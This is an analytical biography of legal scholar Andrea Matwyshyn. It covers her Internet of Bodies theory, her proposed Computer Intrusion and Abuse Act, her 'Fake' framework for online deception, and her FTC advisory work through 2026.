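In the second part of the article, Matwyshyn turns from injury to control of the mind. Legal scholars often defend a person's rights over their own body with Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy. She thinks they have overlooked an earlier step, which Kant called heautonomy in the *Critique of Judgment*. In her reading, autonomy is the freedom others can see when a person acts or speaks, and heautonomy is the private deliberation beforehand, in which they take in information and set the rules for their own judgement. Without heautonomy, an action may look free even though someone else has shaped the thinking behind it.

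A melded device could damage this deliberation in two ways. A company or government with a live feed from the brain could observe thoughts the person had not chosen to express, and an attacker could alter what the person perceives or how the brain processes it. She thought such attacks were inevitable once the devices existed, given the record of every earlier connected product. She wanted the protection of heautonomy to guide the field, because democracy depends on citizens who can make up their own minds.

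Artificial intelligence plays a small part in this argument. Matwyshyn includes it in her definition and notes that body-connected devices increasingly use machine learning, which has the security faults of other software and some of its own. She left those added risks to a separate paper. She describes a threat to heautonomy from outsiders with access to the device, and does not argue that an AI system would take over a person's judgement.

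Her account of Kant is open to challenge. In the passage she quotes, "autonomy" means that judgement prescribes a law to nature, and "heautonomy" means that it prescribes one to itself for thinking about nature. Kant is explaining how people look for order in the world. The philosopher Juliet Floyd, on whom she relies, compares this to a judge deciding whether a hard case falls under a rule. Matwyshyn's picture of a "hermetically sealed self", free from outside pressure, goes well beyond what Kant or Floyd says. It also fits poorly with the views of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose ideas she had borrowed in *Technoconsen(t)sus*. He held that people learn to think through exchanges with others.

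Matwyshyn sets no threshold for how much outside influence is too much, and a court would need one because advertising and medication also change how people deliberate. Heautonomy is more useful for deciding whether someone may extract a thought at all. In 2017 an Ohio judge admitted data from a defendant's pacemaker in an arson case, after a cardiologist had called the defendant's account of escaping the fire "highly improbable". Matwyshyn asked whether data from a brain implant would be more like a fingerprint, which the police can compel a suspect to give, or like testimony, which they cannot. If heautonomy deserves protection, the data should be treated as testimony.

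She also wrote a companion essay, *The Internet of Latour's Things*, which she cited in 2019 as an unpublished manuscript. The title refers to Bruno Latour, a French thinker who studied how people and objects together make up a society. In the essay she proposes a scale of "technohumanity" with at least five positions, from a human being with mechanical extensions at one end to "AI simulation theory" at the other. A society's place on the scale depends on whether it regards the body as something to preserve or as an old "operating system" that needs an upgrade. She thinks people who disagree about the right position are the hardest to govern, and turns to Latour's work for help.

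### RAND, the World Economic Forum and the objections

Two large institutions took up the concept in 2020. In an October report for RAND, an American research organisation, Lee, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) credited Matwyshyn with first applying the term to law and policy. They described devices that monitor the body, collect personal information and send it over the internet. RAND's *The Internet of Bodies* (2020), a web page and video about the report, starts with heart monitors and sleep trackers. The World Economic Forum came to the subject during the pandemic, through work on how to share health data from consumer wearables. In August, the forum's *The internet of bodies is here* warned of threats to privacy and of discrimination in employment, education, finance and health insurance. It is not known whether the forum took the idea from Matwyshyn.

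Both therefore made data more central than she had. She separated the Internet of Bodies from the Internet of Things because code could now injure people, whereas a leak from a sleep tracker is an ordinary privacy problem. The broader usage made the term popular but less precise. *Rand calls for government leadership of Internet of Bodies*, a trade-press article in Biometric Update, accused RAND of overstating by calling connected devices such as smart refrigerators "ubiquitous" in American homes. A later RAND defence study listed the Internet of Bodies beside gene editing and AI as a way to improve human performance. The artist and researcher Ghislaine Boddington, who had used the phrase independently, came to it from dance. In *The Internet of Bodies*, Boddington (2021) wrote about bringing people together when they could not meet in person.

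Matwyshyn's own usage had varied too. In *The Internet of Bodies*, Horrigan quotes her as saying the term refers to "the legal and policy implications" of using the body as a technology platform. That describes a field of study, which can reasonably include a headband. A court deciding who must pay for an injury needs a narrower category, such as devices whose failure can directly harm the wearer.

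One might also object that medical-device law already covers the dangerous cases. The 2017 pacemaker recall supports this, since the FDA acted under powers it already had. Her case for new law is strongest on two points that this objection doesn't address. A recall does not compensate the people a product has hurt, and a recreational implant may never come before the FDA.

### The prediction in 2026

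US regulation of medical devices has moved towards her proposals. A law that Congress passed in December 2022 requires the maker of a new internet-capable device to give the FDA a plan for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and a list of the device's software components. She had wanted the agency to publish the list, but the law does not require it to, and gives injured patients no right to sue. The law is not known to have drawn on her article. The FDA had already suggested a list of components in draft guidance in October 2018, a year before the article appeared.

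Courts have increasingly treated physical injury differently from data loss, as she expected. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people whose inaccurate credit files had never reached a third party could not claim damages in federal court for the risk of harm alone. Plaintiffs with physical injuries have had more success, although the best-known recent case did not involve a body-connected device. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

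*Garcia* supports her view that a death can lead a court to treat software as a product. It does not confirm her account of how this would happen, because the alleged harm came from conversation and not from hardware attached to the body. There is no sign that her work influenced the decision. *Riegel* still blocks many claims over the implants at the centre of her article, and the United States has no general rule that software makers must pay for injuries their code causes.

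The European Union has gone further. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace a 1985 law, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive is broader than her prediction because consumers can claim for destroyed or corrupted personal files as well as for injury. No known evidence connects the reform with Matwyshyn. A maker cannot use a licence to exclude this liability. If a newly sold artificial pancreas gave a European patient the wrong dose because its maker had failed to supply a necessary security update, the patient could claim compensation without proving negligence, even if an attacker had exploited the flaw.

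## Penn State, a second period in government and work on AI, 2019 to 2026

Matwyshyn moved to Pennsylvania State University in 2019, the year her main article on the Internet of Bodies appeared. She became a professor in both the law and engineering schools, and associate dean for innovation and technology at Penn State Law in University Park. She was also a fellow of the Library of Congress's John W. Kluge Center until 2021. The Hewlett Foundation supported her research in 2019 and later funded a textbook that grew out of it.

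At Penn State she founded the Policy Innovation Lab of Tomorrow (PILOT Lab), an interdisciplinary group that works on technology policy. The Craig Newmark Foundation has funded some of its research, and Microsoft supports a programme in which law students and postdoctoral researchers work with the lab under her supervision. Matwyshyn discloses this funding, which matters because Microsoft has a large stake in the liability rules she wants to change. She says she consults for federal agencies but not for companies.

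In 2021 she became founding director of the Anuncia Donecia Songsong Manglona Lab for Gender and Economic Equity, after Katie Moussouris gave $1 million to set it up. Moussouris is a security specialist who started Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and later sued the company, alleging that it paid and promoted women less than men. The lab combines research with a legal clinic and addresses the shortage of women in technology careers, the subject of Matwyshyn's doctorate. Penn State Dickinson Law's biography of her describes both labs but names no report, court case or policy change that came from either.

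### Replacing the anti-hacking statute

While still at Northeastern, Matwyshyn had criticized the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which security researchers still faced legal risk after they won their copyright exemption. Matwyshyn and Pell (2019), in *Broken*, called the act "unsalvageable" and drafted a replacement. Her co-author, Stephanie Pell, taught at West Point's Army Cyber Institute.

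The act, which dates from 1984, punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have. Congress never defined authorisation, and the statute covers almost every networked device in the world. In *United States v. Drew* (2009), prosecutors used the act against Lori Drew, an adult who had created a Myspace profile for an invented 16-year-old boy and used it to exchange messages with a 13-year-old girl. The girl killed herself after the "boy" rejected her. Prosecutors argued that Drew had no authorisation to use the site because false profiles broke its terms of service. The jury convicted her of two misdemeanours, but the judge set the verdict aside. He held that making it a crime to knowingly break a website's terms would give users too little warning and set too few limits on law enforcement.

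Companies can also sue under the act, and judges use rulings from those lawsuits to interpret it in criminal cases. Matwyshyn and Pell warned that a frivolous commercial claim could therefore widen criminal law. They also thought the act provided too little authority and too little oversight for officials and companies working together against spreading malware. Their example was a program that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988 as a proof of concept. Because he had made a mathematical error, it copied itself far too fast and slowed about a tenth of the machines then on the internet. They compared him to "Typhoid Mary" Mallon, the New York cook who unintentionally infected her diners.

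Their proposed Computer Intrusion and Abuse Act would drop the idea of authorisation. A court would ask whether the accused had damaged a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, what they intended, and whether the owner had consented. Drew would not be guilty of intrusion under this test, because a false profile damages none of those properties. Security researchers could avoid conviction by proving that their work met the conditions of an affirmative defence. The bill would also create offences of impersonating someone with a login credential, abusing a government position of trust and spreading epidemic malware. Nobody could bring a civil lawsuit under it.

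The Supreme Court and the Justice Department have since made part of this change. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court ruled for a police sergeant who had searched a licence plate database in return for money. It held that people do not violate the statute by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. The ruling removed much of the danger that Matwyshyn and Pell saw in the statute, but the offence they proposed for government insiders would probably have covered the sergeant's conduct. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it, so a defence written into the statute would be more secure.

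Ending civil lawsuits is the part of the plan most open to objection. Microsoft has used civil claims under the act, along with other claims, to get court orders against botnets, or networks of hijacked computers. Repeal would remove one of its legal grounds for doing so, unless the new malware offence gave companies an equally quick way into court. The comparison with disease is also limited, because a criminal court usually has to consider intent, while a health officer can isolate a carrier without doing so.

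### Fakery as a security problem

After *Broken*, Matwyshyn wrote *Unavailable*, an article on system failures that can happen without an intruder. *Fake* (2021), written with the computer scientist Miranda Mowbray, applies the idea of integrity to what people read and watch online. Someone who posts a doctored video corrupts information that others rely on, much as an attacker does by altering a hospital's records. The article divides internet fakery into manipulation, impersonation, sequestering and toxicity, and calls them the "Four Tarantulas of the Fakopalypse". The name comes partly from an AT&T office in the 1990s whose staff gave up the basement to a colony of tarantulas and hoped for the best. Matwyshyn and Mowbray thought internet regulation had taken much the same approach.

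Two developments worried them most. One was the "long con", in which a swindler gains a victim's confidence over time. Personal data collected online make it easier to pick out likely victims and manipulate each one. The other was what they called a "PSYOP industrial complex". They feared that marketing companies were hiring people from military psychological operations and using military methods on civilians, with messages tailored to each person.

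Matwyshyn and Mowbray borrowed a distinction from computer science between trusted and trustworthy systems. A trusted component is one whose failure would break the system's security, while a trustworthy component won't fail. A victim may trust a swindler completely, so how much people trust something is a poor guide to whether they are safe. Matwyshyn and Mowbray wanted the law to regulate untrustworthiness instead. Their "NICE" framework covers the legal nature of the fake content or conduct, what the faker intended and knew, and how sensitive the context is.

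Two people might use AI to imitate the same politician's voice, one for an obvious parody and the other to phone voters for donations and keep the money. The tool is the same, but the law treats satire and fraud differently, and only the second person means to deceive anyone. A false message about where to vote would be more serious on the eve of an election than a year before it. The framework also requires a closer look at motive than *Hacking Speech* did. In that paper Matwyshyn was willing to accept speakers' own accounts of their goals, which a court could hardly do with a con artist.

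Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts, who had studied false information in the 2016 presidential election, preferred to analyse politics and commerce separately because democracy and consumer protection rest on different values. Matwyshyn and Mowbray combined them, arguing that political and commercial fakery have always overlapped in practice and that First Amendment law was bringing them together. They are persuasive about the techniques, since a tool that finds likely buyers can also find likely voters.

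The legal remedies are harder to combine. The FTC can act against a cosmetics company whose employees post fake reviews of its products, as it did in one of the article's examples. No agency has similar power over political lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, and most of the justices refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. The framework can account for this through the legal nature of the content, but it then leads to different answers for politics and commerce, which is close to the separation Benkler and his colleagues wanted.

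### Back at the FTC

Matwyshyn returned to the FTC in spring 2022, when it appointed her to its Bureau of Consumer Protection. She had previously served at the agency in 2014. Her biography gives her new title as Senior Special Advisor on Law, Technology, and the Digital Economy. The FTC's *Justification and Approval of Employment of Expert/Consultant*, which officials signed that April, gives a slightly different title and shows that she worked without pay.

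The form gave her two main tasks. She was to work chiefly on a study of social media and video streaming companies, under a power that lets the FTC demand information from businesses without accusing them of wrongdoing. She was also to lead research on fraud, using the agency's database of consumer complaints to see how online platforms were changing the ways con artists and multi-level marketing schemes reach people. The fraud research was very close in subject to the "long con" described in *Fake*.

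The FTC published a staff report from the study in September 2024, after her appointment had ended. Staff found that the companies collected and kept vast amounts of personal data, and that users had little control over how algorithms and AI systems used it. That year the agency also adopted rules against impersonating businesses or government bodies and against fake reviews, including those written by AI. She is not known to have contributed to the report's text or to either rule.

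Her appointment form became public through a dispute about the FTC's unpaid advisers. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the FTC's Unpaid Consultant and Expert Program* (2022), dated 1 August, made three recommendations. According to the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), the programme lacked a comprehensive system of controls, and the agency did not choose its advisers in a uniform or transparent way. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022) reported nine recruits and said that the agency's chair, Lina Khan, had expanded the practice in 2021. The nine worked in the Office of Policy Planning, so Matwyshyn was not one of them.

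On 18 August eight Republican senators, including Mike Lee and Chuck Grassley, sent Khan 16 questions. Federal rules allow outside experts to advise an agency but not to make its final policy decisions, and the senators suspected that the FTC had broken them. They asked for the job description of every unpaid adviser since January 2021. Khan attached the forms to her reply, and Matwyshyn's is now on Lee's Senate website. Matwyshyn did not testify in this exchange, and the documents contain no argument by her.

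In her reply, FTC chair Khan wrote that Matwyshyn reported to the bureau's director, Samuel Levine, and that staff had approached the experts for their known expertise instead of advertising the posts. The experts could see confidential information when their work required it. Before starting, they had to disclose their finances and go through an ethics review. They also signed nondisclosure agreements. Khan added that the rules let an expert lead a specific project, which would cover Matwyshyn's fraud research.

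The original form's description of Matwyshyn as having "an integral role in the Commission's strategic direction" is harder to defend, because it sounds like more than advice. The FTC attached amended job descriptions stating that the experts would not determine policy or manage staff, and promised clearer rules for future appointments. The original wording does not prove that she ever made a decision reserved for officials.

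From 2022 to 2023 she also served as Senior Special Advisor on Information Security and Data Privacy in the Office of Enforcement of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending and banking. Her biography lists the role but doesn't describe any cases or reports. It also lists undated work advising the FDA's medical device centre on cybersecurity policy. That advice is not public, so it is unclear whether it influenced the FDA's later approach to the devices she had written about.

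### Artificial intelligence and her present post

Matwyshyn sits on the steering committee of Penn State's Center for Socially Responsible AI. Her FTC form lists AI among her academic fields, but not among her duties. Penn State's research database shows no activity by her after 2022, though such databases are often incomplete.

Her best-documented treatment of AI outside the Internet of Bodies is the passage in *Fake* on "deep fakes", realistic false recordings usually made with machine learning. *Fake* treats them as manipulated content and cites the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who warned that convincing fakes make it easier for a guilty person to dismiss a genuine recording as false, an effect they call the "liar's dividend". It also cites Mary Anne Franks and Ari Waldman, who argue that deep fakes harm the free speech of the people they imitate. If so, there are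 speech interests on both sides, which complicates the usual First Amendment objection to regulation.

*Fake* implies that the law should judge whoever makes or uses a fake by their intent, their knowledge and the setting. This works well when a person directs the deception, but less well when a chatbot invents a damaging claim about someone without anyone intending it. A court would then have to ask what the chatbot's maker knew about such errors and whether it took reasonable care, which is closer to the product liability questions in Matwyshyn's earlier work. She is not known to have published an answer for that case, or to have taken a position on AI alignment or on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

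She is now Professor of Law and Engineering Policy at Penn State Dickinson Law, based in Carlisle, and a professor in the engineering school. She remains the founding faculty director of both labs. Neither Penn State Dickinson Law's *Media Guide* nor her biography there lists her as an associate dean. An older Penn State page still gives her that title at Penn State Law, which the university has since merged with its Carlisle law school. The combined school teaches in both places and welcomed new students at each in August, according to The Sentinel's *Penn State Dickinson Law marks 2026 convocation at two campuses* (2026). The merger may explain why she no longer has the title, but the university is not known to have announced when or why her term ended.
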